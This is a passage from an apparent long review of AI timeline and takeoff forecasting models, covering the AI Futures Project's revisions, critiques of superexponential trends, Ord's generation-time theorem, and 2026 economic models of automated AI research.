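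A separate takeoff model covered a series of milestones from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. For each step between them, the group estimated how long human researchers would need on their own, then simulated how much faster the work would go with the AI available at the time.

### titotal's critique and the group's reply

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. One objection was that on the superexponential curve, the time until the horizon becomes infinite, T/α, doesn't depend on the starting horizon. It would be 45 months even if today's AI could manage only a nanosecond of work. titotal also fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's data. Both fitted almost equally well, so past data were not enough to tell which was right, just as they were not enough to determine the ceiling of a sigmoid.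 In 2030, one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

Other objections concerned the code. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated that AI assistance made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The simulation also never used the curve that the group had fitted to RE-Bench scores. The forecasters instead entered their own estimates of the date for RE-Bench, and Lifland said the curve had "informed" those estimates.

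The group conceded several of these points in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. A bug in the formula for AI's effect on research had caused most of the poor fit to the past, and fixing it delayed the median by nine months. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the group's own moved the median under Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Fixing the bug also made the superexponential curve match past horizons much better. The group attributed this to luck because it had not checked the match before publication.

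However, the group defended superexponential growth and said it should have given this possibility more than 45%. It argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, and that only superexponential growth can reach infinity with finite compute. It also argued that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills for managing long projects, so an AI able to do thousand-year tasks would need to learn little more to do two-thousand-year ones.

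These arguments make it plausible that doublings eventually get easier. But the forecast for 2027 depended on each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and on the effect starting at a horizon of 15 minutes, and the arguments don't establish either assumption.

### The three stages of the new model

The AI Futures Model uses one set of equations to simulate progress at a leading AI company from the present to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project divides the process into three stages because the main drivers of progress change along the way.

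The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, which can replace the company's entire coding staff. As before, the forecaster extends METR's trend and guesses what horizon an Automated Coder would need. But the horizon now depends on effective compute, not directly on the calendar. If growth in chip supplies or investment slows, the horizon grows more slowly, and if AI speeds up research, it grows faster. The user can choose an exponential, superexponential or subexponential curve.

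The second stage is about research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Automated coding lets a company prepare experiments faster, but the company still needs chips to run them. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which has the taste of the best human researcher and makes human researchers unnecessary. The length of the stage depends on how far coding speeds up research before compute becomes the bottleneck, how good AI's taste is when the Automated Coder arrives, and how quickly that taste improves.

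In the third stage, AI improves itself without human help. One milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another is superintelligence, which the group defines as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. The model tracks research ability, which the group converts into general ability using a method it describes as very rough.

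Progress in this stage can accelerate even if compute and coding stop improving, which the group calls a taste-only singularity. This happens if AI's taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, much as returns to research above 1 produce acceleration in Jones's equation. To estimate how fast taste improves, the group looked at how quickly AI had moved through the range of human performance on other measures.

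### Where the five years came from

When all parameters are set to Lifland's medians and both models assume superexponential growth, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moves from January 2027 to December 2031. The group broke down the difference as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mainly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
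| Slower growth in the company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments added as an input to research | 1 year |

The largest change includes a correction for diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, algorithmic efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In Jones's equation, doubling research effort raises the growth rate only temporarily, and the level of technology ends up 2^r times higher than it would have been, where r is the returns to research. If r is 1.5, that is a gain of about 2.8-fold. The group had not noticed that its old equations left out diminishing returns.

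The rest of the two years came from lower estimates of how much AI helps with research before it reaches the superhuman level. The old model assumed that an AI halfway to a superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would also be halfway to a superhuman coder's effect on research, measured on a log scale. In the new model, such an AI has a much smaller effect. Half of this difference came from a bug and the other half from an optimistic choice of formula.

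Adding experiment compute also changed the model's structure. In the old version, software progress depended on labour alone, so nothing could stop a growing population of AI programmers from speeding it up.

About three of the five years therefore came from changes to the equations, including the bug fix, and two from new numbers. Only 0.6 years came clearly from new evidence, which was that 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the group expected. The AI Futures Project says that modelling improvements changed its views more than new data did. The division is approximate because the changes interact, so the size of each could depend on the order in which the group made them.

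Using a superexponential curve in both models also makes the shift look larger. With exponential growth, the old model gave September 2028, a little over three years before the new date. Corrections made after titotal's critique had already moved the old model's median by 27 months, so a large part of the shift did not require a new framework.

### A slower takeoff with fewer extremes

The new model also gives a slower median takeoff from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, mainly because it assumes AI's research taste improves more slowly.

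The two models differ in how quickly AI's speed-up of research doubles after full automation. In the old model, which held compute fixed, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. In the new model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long as the previous one if only taste improves. Ten doublings would then take 26 times as long as the first, compared with 3.2 times in the old model.

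Under the growth law dA/dt = kA^p, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If A stands for the speed-up, the old ratio corresponds to a p of about 1.5 and the new one to about 0.74. The revision moved the median from explosive growth to growth that slows unless compute increases or coding improves.

The uncertainty remains large. In 38% of simulations, doublings get faster through taste alone, and in 17% they speed up at least as fast as in the old model. The new model also includes growing compute and some further gains from coding, so it still assigns a 38% chance to a takeoff at least as fast as the old median. More chips can also restart an intelligence explosion that has fizzled out, so the new model assigns less probability than the old one to very slow takeoffs as well as very fast ones.

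### Switching the curve

Kokotajlo tested how much the superexponential assumption matters under his own parameters. Replacing it with an exponential trend delayed his forecast for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. But when he also used the four-month doubling time of recent AI systems, the exponential trend led to a forecast of 2030, only about a year later than his original. The effect of the superexponential assumption therefore depends on the doubling time.

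He wasn't sure that the other parameters should stay fixed in this test. The required horizon is a guess, and someone who expects exponential growth may also have a different view of what a given horizon means. He could not say whether an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or one of 100 years. At four months per doubling, growing from the first to the second would take almost three and a half years.

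The recent speed-up in the data doesn't settle the question either. It could be the start of superexponential growth, but Kokotajlo thought it more likely that companies had caused it by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts. Other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones that nobody expected to grow superexponentially. Companies can't keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace once it takes up most of their training compute.

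### Adjustments by judgement

The forecasters adjust the model's results when making their own forecasts. In December 2025, the model's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030 and its 90th percentile was 2062, but Lifland set his own at mid-2032 and 2085. He expected undiscovered mistakes to make the model's dates too early on balance, and thought that a shortage of training data, which the model doesn't represent separately, could slow progress. His experience with the old model also supported choosing later dates. When that model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, he set his median at 2030, which later looked closer to the truth.

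For takeoff, he adjusted in the other direction, raising the probability of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. The model leaves out AI's contribution to chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which he thought could matter within a year or more. Companies with abundant AI labour could also switch to research that needs less compute.

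Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides. He also trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines. He thought disagreements about how to model takeoff, which reflect structural uncertainty, mattered more at this stage than evidence about particular parameters. Forecasters can use judgement to adjust for this uncertainty, but other people can't easily check whether the adjustment is the right size.

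### New anchors and a faster trend

The next revisions, published in April 2026 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), made the forecasts earlier instead. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. This time the change came mainly from new evidence. METR's enlarged task set and its results for new systems led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also reduced the required 80% horizon from three years to one. At a constant four months per doubling, reducing the required horizon brings the date forward by about six months.

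By August the group had become dissatisfied with time horizons as the basis for its forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that no finite horizon might correspond to an Automated Coder. They added two alternatives, the revenue of AI companies and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

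time to the Automated Coder = D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is the current uplift, U is the uplift at which coding is fully automated, and D is the time it takes for uplift minus 1 to double. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. With these values, the formula gives 21 months, or about May 2028.

Raising the final uplift to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. The method is therefore much less sensitive to how the milestone is defined than a method based on time horizons. Its weakness is that today's uplift is uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. With a starting uplift of 1.04, the formula gives more than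 three and a half years.

Kokotajlo gained some confidence because horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the parameters for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The August version also simulates the training runs of the leading AI system. Earlier versions applied algorithmic improvements without allowing for the time needed to train a new system with them. The change slowed the forecast takeoff and made very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasts now also assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown.

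### The forecast after METR's report on Anthropic

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed led to another revision in November 2026. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the past pace plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of such a speed-up by November had been below 4% even under the group's most aggressive set of parameters.

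They then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Linear trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential trend in uplift reported by employees | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Trend in research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
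| AI Futures Model, only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last forecast uses the model's equations and parameter ranges unchanged, but includes only the simulations that match METR's estimate. The forecast date moves later if the simulations must also show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because that speed-up implies slower growth in AI's contribution.

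All the forecasters now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will follow before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

Filtering uses the surprise to update the parameters, but it keeps the same equations. If those equations are wrong, the few simulations that match METR's estimate may do so for the wrong reasons, and their forecasts for 2027 could be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's failure in its parameters and structure but reached no firm conclusion. Their other methods don't depend on the full model, so they make a date around 2027 or 2028 more credible than the filtered result alone would, though they rely heavily on recent data from one company.

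In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam is more sceptical, because the slow growth he found in OpenAI's 80% horizon also falls far short of the *AI 2027* scenario. His finding conflicts with METR's report less directly than it seems to, because METR estimated the overall pace of progress at Anthropic, while the 80% horizon measures the length of tasks that AI completes reliably.

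### A six-week delay worth two or three days

The group has also used its model to estimate the effect of slowing down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest phase of training a language model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

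Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that delaying an Anthropic training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay. This estimate depends crucially on the assumption that research and development continue during the delay. Anthropic's staff and its existing AI can keep running experiments and improving algorithms, and the postponed run can use what they find. In most of the group's simulations, software contributes more to progress than additional training compute does, so delaying one run does not stop the main source of progress. If progress depended mainly on each new pretrained model, the same delay could postpone dangerous capabilities by up to six weeks.

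Lifland thinks the model's estimate of the effect is slightly too low. The figure also covers only the delay in pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would slow the research that the estimate assumes will continue.

A rule that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He estimates that the longer wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

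Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same takeoff model and found that a 14-day waiting period delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day one by 126 days. The delay is longer than the waiting period because the wait recurs with every new AI model, but it stays modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

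## Self-improvement in continuous time and in steps

Every new AI model brings another waiting period, so the effect of these waits depends on how many models developers train during takeoff. Many equations for AI self-improvement instead treat progress as continuous, with each small improvement speeding up research immediately. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, Ord argues that both this simplification and the usual practice of raising capability to a power make growth to infinity look easier to achieve than it is.

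### A test for growth to infinity

Under the growth law dA/dt = kA^p, all faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date, because each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. To find out whether the same is true of other equations, Ord replaces kA^p with any positive function f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes

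t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral converges, progress speeds up so quickly that all the remaining gains take a finite amount of time, and A reaches infinity at time t*. Otherwise, A eventually passes every level but is finite at every date.

The equation dA/dt = A log A fails this test. It makes the logarithm of A grow exponentially, so A squares at regular intervals. Going from 10 to 100 takes as long as going from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million. This growth is double-exponential, but A does not become infinite in finite time, because that would take infinitely many squarings of equal duration.

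Such growth would occur if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from each other. Ord admits that the range between exponential growth and growth to infinity is narrow in continuous models. Duplicated work, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily push growth out of this range.

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes work by economists who call a path of knowledge plausible only if knowledge neither becomes infinite nor starts from zero at a finite date. Among power laws, only p = 1 meets both conditions, so the requirement forces growth to be exponential without any reference to data. Sandberg objects that a simplified model doesn't have to hold for all time. It may describe growth well for a while and then fail when some omitted factor becomes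 important.

### The models of Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years. He assumed that this rate was proportional to the size of the computer science community, including its artificial members. Once there were as many AI researchers as human ones, the halving time would fall to two years. Cheaper computing would then allow more AI researchers, who would make computing cheaper still.

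In his equations, c is the size of the community, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is spending:

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

A is a constant that sets the pace of improvement, and c and x both start at 1. If R is 1, enough to buy a second community within a year at initial prices, c reaches infinity in less than five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, between 21 and 22. The time required therefore grows much more slowly than spending falls.

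Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case. In his equations, c passes 100 only about six weeks before it becomes infinite, so the date of the infinity is a good estimate of when hundredfold growth would occur, provided the equations hold until then.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest assumptions under which growth still reaches infinity in finite time. He began with knowledge that accumulates steadily and makes computers exponentially faster, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge, growth reaches infinity. This still happens if their speed rises only with the square of knowledge, but if speed is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential.

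He returned to the threshold four years later. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the power law with an exponent of (n+1)/n, starting from x = 1:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n) gives x(t) = (n/(n − t))^n

This becomes infinite at t = n. If time is in years, that takes five years with an exponent of 1.2 and a hundred with 1.01. He also found that dx/dt = x(1 + log x) gives double-exponential growth, which stays finite at any finite time, but that squaring the factor in brackets makes x infinite in finite time again.

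The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred the logarithmic form because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. His "law of accelerating returns", as Sandberg summarises it, has two feedback loops. Better tools help people make the next tools, and as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it. Each method eventually exhausts its potential, and growth continues only if another replaces it.

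### Improvement one generation at a time

When a microphone picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to go round the feedback loop, so the volume rises in small jumps. In AI development, one trip round the loop may take months. The usual equations treat this growth as continuous. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), for example, derives its continuous model from separate updates by letting the time between them shrink to zero.

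The equation dA/dt = A² shows how much the choice between continuous time and steps can matter. If A starts at 1 and time is measured in years, A reaches 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven months, and infinity after one year. If A instead increases by A² once a year, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. The number of digits roughly doubles each year, so growth is double-exponential. If A increases by A²/10 ten times a year, it passes 1,000 after 1.5 years and a million after 1.6. Shorter steps bring the dates closer to those of the continuous model, but A stays finite at any fixed step length.

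Ord therefore treats the length of each step as a separate quantity, the generation time. It is the time that an improvement takes to go once round the feedback loop and contribute to the next improvement. If the nth generation takes time Tₙ and ends with capability Aₙ, his theorem states that capability reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum, and
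- Aₙ eventually exceeds every finite level.

Both conditions are necessary. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many generations fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount. If capability has a ceiling, even infinitely many generations can't take it past that ceiling.

The size of each generation's gain greatly affects a forecast, though it hardly matters for the theorem. In one of Ord's examples, generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. These times sum to infinity, so A never becomes infinite, but starting from 1 it reaches a 620-digit number in just over two years. In his contrasting example, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. A becomes infinite after about a century, but it grows only about seventyfold in the first 50 years.

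Generation time also differs from doubling time, which many forecasters track. Suppose every generation takes six months and successive generations improve capability by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time falls from 6 months to 3, 1.5 and 0.75, but there are still two generations a year. A forecaster who extrapolated the fall in doubling times could predict that capability becomes infinite in finite time, which the fixed generation time rules out.

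### A minimum generation time

In a simplified version of Solomonoff's idea, each generation doubles research speed, so the next takes half as long. If the generations last 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, their lengths add up to 4 years, so research speed doubles infinitely many times and reaches infinity within 4 years.

If each generation must take at least three months, the first four proceed as before and raise capability 16-fold in 3.75 years. Capability then doubles every three months. This growth is exponential, at 16-fold a year, so capability never becomes infinite. The table shows how the minimum affects the dates.

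| Shortest possible generation | Years to a 16-fold gain | Years to a thousandfold gain | Years to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 3.75 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 month | 3.75 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| 3 months | 3.75 | 5.25 | 7.75 |
| 6 months | 4.0 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 years (no speed-up) | 8.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |

Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum time that a loop of self-improvement can take. A loop could take decades if it involves a new chip-making technology, months if it involves better pretraining, or seconds if it only changes the software around a model. The fastest loops affect only a small part of AI development, so he expects them to run out of improvements if the slower parts stay the same.

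He finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would pass through several phases. Growth starts out exponential at the pace of human research. It becomes faster than exponential while automation shortens the generations, then returns to exponential at a much higher rate once the generations can't get any shorter. Finally, it levels off as AI approaches some limit, perhaps in hardware, algorithms or training data. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise calls sustained growth towards infinity a strong assumption, because friction usually bends such curves into an S-shape long before the date when they would reach infinity.

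*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a continuous equation that includes a delay τ between an improvement and its effect on research. Burtsev defines a reproduction number, R, as the boost that an improvement gives to later research, relative to how much harder research gets. A small gain grows from cycle to cycle if R is above 1, but its growth rate can't exceed ln R/τ, however productive research becomes. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, the gain takes at least six months to double.

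Forecasts can vary widely even when the delay is known. Burtsev simulated progress towards a fixed limit, placing human-level AI halfway there and superintelligence four-fifths of the way. Without feedback, human-level AI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. With the delay fixed at half a year, that 72-year gap shrinks to 53 years when feedback is weak and to less than six months when it is very strong. He chose the feedback strengths for illustration because no direct estimates exist. The simulations therefore can't date takeoff, but they show that a forecast needs both the gain per cycle and the cycle's length.

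### Does retraining prevent an explosion?

Davidson does not appear to have published a reply to Ord, but he had already considered an important part of the objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He estimated very roughly that, with AI research fully automated, software must double about five times for the pace of software progress to double, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.2.

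Developers must also halve training time for the whole cycle to go twice as fast. They can do this with one further doubling of training efficiency if they use it to train an equally capable model on half the compute, instead of a better model on the same compute. The pace of the whole cycle then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, and the exponent falls to about 1.17. In Moravec's equation, n rises from 5 to 6 and the solution takes 20% longer to reach infinity. Retraining slows faster explosions proportionally more, because if one software doubling would otherwise be enough, retraining raises the requirement to two.

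Davidson's numerical model produces a much longer delay. It starts when AI has just automated AI research, software doubles about once a month, and the latest training run has taken 100 days. In one case, software reaches infinity after about 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it, or 10 months with it if the initial run takes 30 days. The delay is longer than in the 20% estimate because this model starts with training runs still long and progress already about ten times as fast as in early 2025, while the 20% estimate assumes that companies have been shortening their runs all along.

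Both calculations allow training time to keep shrinking, but Ord doubts that it can. Davidson acknowledged that retraining could slow progress much more if developers can't spread a training run over enough chips at once. Neither calculation includes improvements that need no retraining from scratch, such as more efficient ways to run a model, and these could make takeoff faster. The disagreement is mainly about how short the important loops can become and how much the shorter ones can achieve alone. Simulating training runs slowed the takeoff that the AI Futures Project forecast, which suggests that these questions affect practical forecasts too.

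### When the form of the equation changes the date

A forecaster who cares about a thousandfold improvement doesn't need to know what happens at infinity. The next table compares exponential growth with two faster laws, a logarithmic law and a power law, all starting from A = 1. A reaches infinity in finite time only under the power law. The two faster laws start at the same speed, and under both, a 1% rise in A initially makes progress 1.2% faster.

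| Gain in A | dA/dt = A | dA/dt = A(1 + 0.2 ln A) | dA/dt = A^1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 1,000 | 6.9 years | 4.3 years | 3.7 years |
| 10,000 | 9.2 years | 5.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 1 million | 13.8 years | 6.6 years | 4.7 years |
| 1 trillion | 27.6 years | 9.4 years | 5.0 years |
| Infinite | Never | Never | 5.0 years |

The two faster laws give nearly the same date for a tenfold gain. For a gain of 10,000, the size of Davidson's best-guess gap between 20% and full automation, they differ by one year. Lowering the power law's exponent from 1.2 to 1.1 increases the time to reach that gain from 4.2 years to 6.0. For gains up to 10,000, the uncertain value of the exponent therefore matters more than whether the curve eventually reaches infinity. The choice between the two laws becomes important for gains of a million or more.

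Whether an equation reaches infinity in finite time is also a poor guide to how fast it grows. The power law with an exponent of 1.01 does reach infinity, but it takes 6.7 years to produce a thousandfold gain, almost as long as an exponential. The equation dA/dt = A(1 + ln A) never does, yet it takes only 2.1 years. It stays ahead of the power law with exponent 1.2 until both exceed 10^64, far beyond any range in which either is likely to hold.

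A minimum generation time can have a larger effect within the practical range. In the earlier example, a six-month minimum delays the thousandfold gain by three years, but a one-month minimum delays it by less than four months. A forecaster who accepts Ord's theorem might therefore still reasonably use a continuous model if the important loops are short.

### Infinite efficiency and infinite intelligence

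The effect of a large or infinite A also depends on what A measures. In many models, A measures efficiency rather than intelligence, and Ord points out that even with unlimited efficiency, current architectures and training methods might fail at tasks with no clear way to score the answers.

Changing the scale can change the apparent type of growth. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. Elo is a logarithm of the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so those odds have grown roughly exponentially. However, taking a logarithm can't make an infinite quantity finite, so the test for infinity has the same result on both scales.

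Other changes of scale can remove the infinity. If an AI system makes fewer and fewer mistakes, the average time between failures may rise to infinity while its reliability reaches 100%. Ord considers METR's time horizon somewhat similar to this average time. The superexponential curve in the *AI 2027* timelines model, which reached an infinite horizon after 45 months, would therefore not imply infinite intelligence even if it were correct. An AI could complete the kinds of tasks METR uses perfectly at any length and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

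### What current growth can reveal

Suppose a capability measure A grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Ord notes that if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. A never reaches infinity, although it increases more than a thousandfold in the first year.

No measurement over a limited period can settle the question, because the test depends on how f(A) behaves at all higher levels. An estimated exponent above 1 is therefore only limited evidence for an explosion. Ord suggests also tracking how the exponent changes and how far generation times can fall, and proposes that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

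He told Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but he warns in his paper that progress could be dangerously fast even without one. If automation made research ten times faster and had no further effect, companies would make as much progress each year as they would in a decade at the human pace.

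## Three 2026 models of automated AI research

Automation could speed up AI research once or keep speeding it up, depending on how strongly better AI feeds back into further research. Three papers from 2026 estimate this feedback with extensions of Jones's equation. In one, growth becomes infinite within six years. In another, a software intelligence explosion occurs in about half of the simulations. The third concludes that the feedback is still too weak to sustain acceleration but is getting stronger.

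### The estimates from 2025

All three papers follow work that Tom Davidson and others at Forethought published in 2025. It starts when AI does all AI research, after which progress accelerates if the returns to research, r, exceed 1.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) lists values of r from several fields: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard type of optimisation problem), 1.4 for training image classifiers and 3.5 for automated problem solvers. These figures count only efficiency, meaning the same result with less computation. Including the value of new abilities raises the estimate, while accounting for a shortage of compute for experiments lowers it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and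 gives a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the growth of software with the growth of the research effort behind it. They concluded that software was probably growing faster, which implies an r above 1. After allowing for limited experiments, they put r between 0.5 and 2.

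Besides improving software, AI could design better chips, for which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate r at about 4, and robots could build more chip factories. The r values of these feedback loops add up, so several loops together can produce acceleration even if none could alone. The researchers estimate the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 75% with chip design added, and 90% with chip production as well. They call these figures very rough, and the figures don't account for regulation or any other deliberate slowdown.

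### Several research sectors and a growing economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) places these loops in a model of the whole economy. Each sector has its own technology, and research in one sector can make research in others more productive. For example, better software helps AI design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. In an additional economic loop, AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more research and compute. Growth becomes explosive, or faster than exponential, if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

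Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the test needs three kinds of data: labour's share of income, the returns to research in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI has automated in each part of the economy. If AI automates the same share of tasks everywhere, growth becomes explosive when that share reaches only 13%. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in final goods production, because research has improved chips unusually quickly.

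In the paper's best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The rule for adding loops helps explain why 5% can matter. If r for software is exactly 1, automating 5% of chip research adds roughly 5% of that loop's r of 4, or 0.2. This puts the total above the threshold even without the economic loop.

Both the 13% threshold and the six-year figure depend on the favourable assumption that more output from automated tasks can always make up for a shortage in the tasks AI can't do. Davidson and colleagues make this assumption by setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1. With 13% of tasks automated, each millionfold increase in AI labour then multiplies the combined output of all tasks by six. With an elasticity of 0.61, about the value in GATE, even unlimited AI labour on the automated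 tasks could raise output by at most 43%.

Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important and call the six-year figure illustrative. They add that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach infinity. But they show that growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. The forecast then depends on the speed of automation as well as the share of tasks automated at one date.

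### Many weak researchers and one strong one

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to measure that speed within AI research. He first changes how the growth equation represents researchers. Jones's equation has a single number for research labour, and an AI workforce enters it as compute multiplied by efficiency. Doubling the number of copies of a system has the same effect as making each copy twice as productive. The equation also implies that if a brilliant researcher counts for 1,000 beginners, 1,001 beginners would outperform her.

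Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students together would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. It also implies that a laboratory could overcome any weakness in its AI by running more copies.

He replaces the single number with a large set of research tasks that all have to be done, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. He defines capability as the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as the amount of work AI gets out of each unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Extra copies of the AI help only with those tasks, so the people doing the rest become a bottleneck.

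The table applies his formula with an elasticity of 0.61. It shows total research capacity as a multiple of what the human staff would achieve alone.

| AI labour, relative to human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 4.2 | 10 |
| 900 times | 5.8 | 200 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 |

Large gains in research capacity require both more capable AI and more AI labour. When AI can do half the tasks, running a hundred times as many copies raises capacity by less than 40%. In the top row, capacity can't exceed 10 even if AI learns to do every task, because the same computers are spread across more tasks.

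Tadepalli's new model still treats an outstanding piece of work within a task as equivalent to a larger amount of adequate work. This assumption is easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. Under it, an AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task. The model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which is central to the AI Futures Model.

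### The conditions for capability and efficiency

Tadepalli holds human staff and the computers that run AI researchers fixed. The level of technology, A, follows Jones's equation, and both kinds of improvement depend on it:

share of tasks that only people can do = A^(−μ)

efficiency = cA^η

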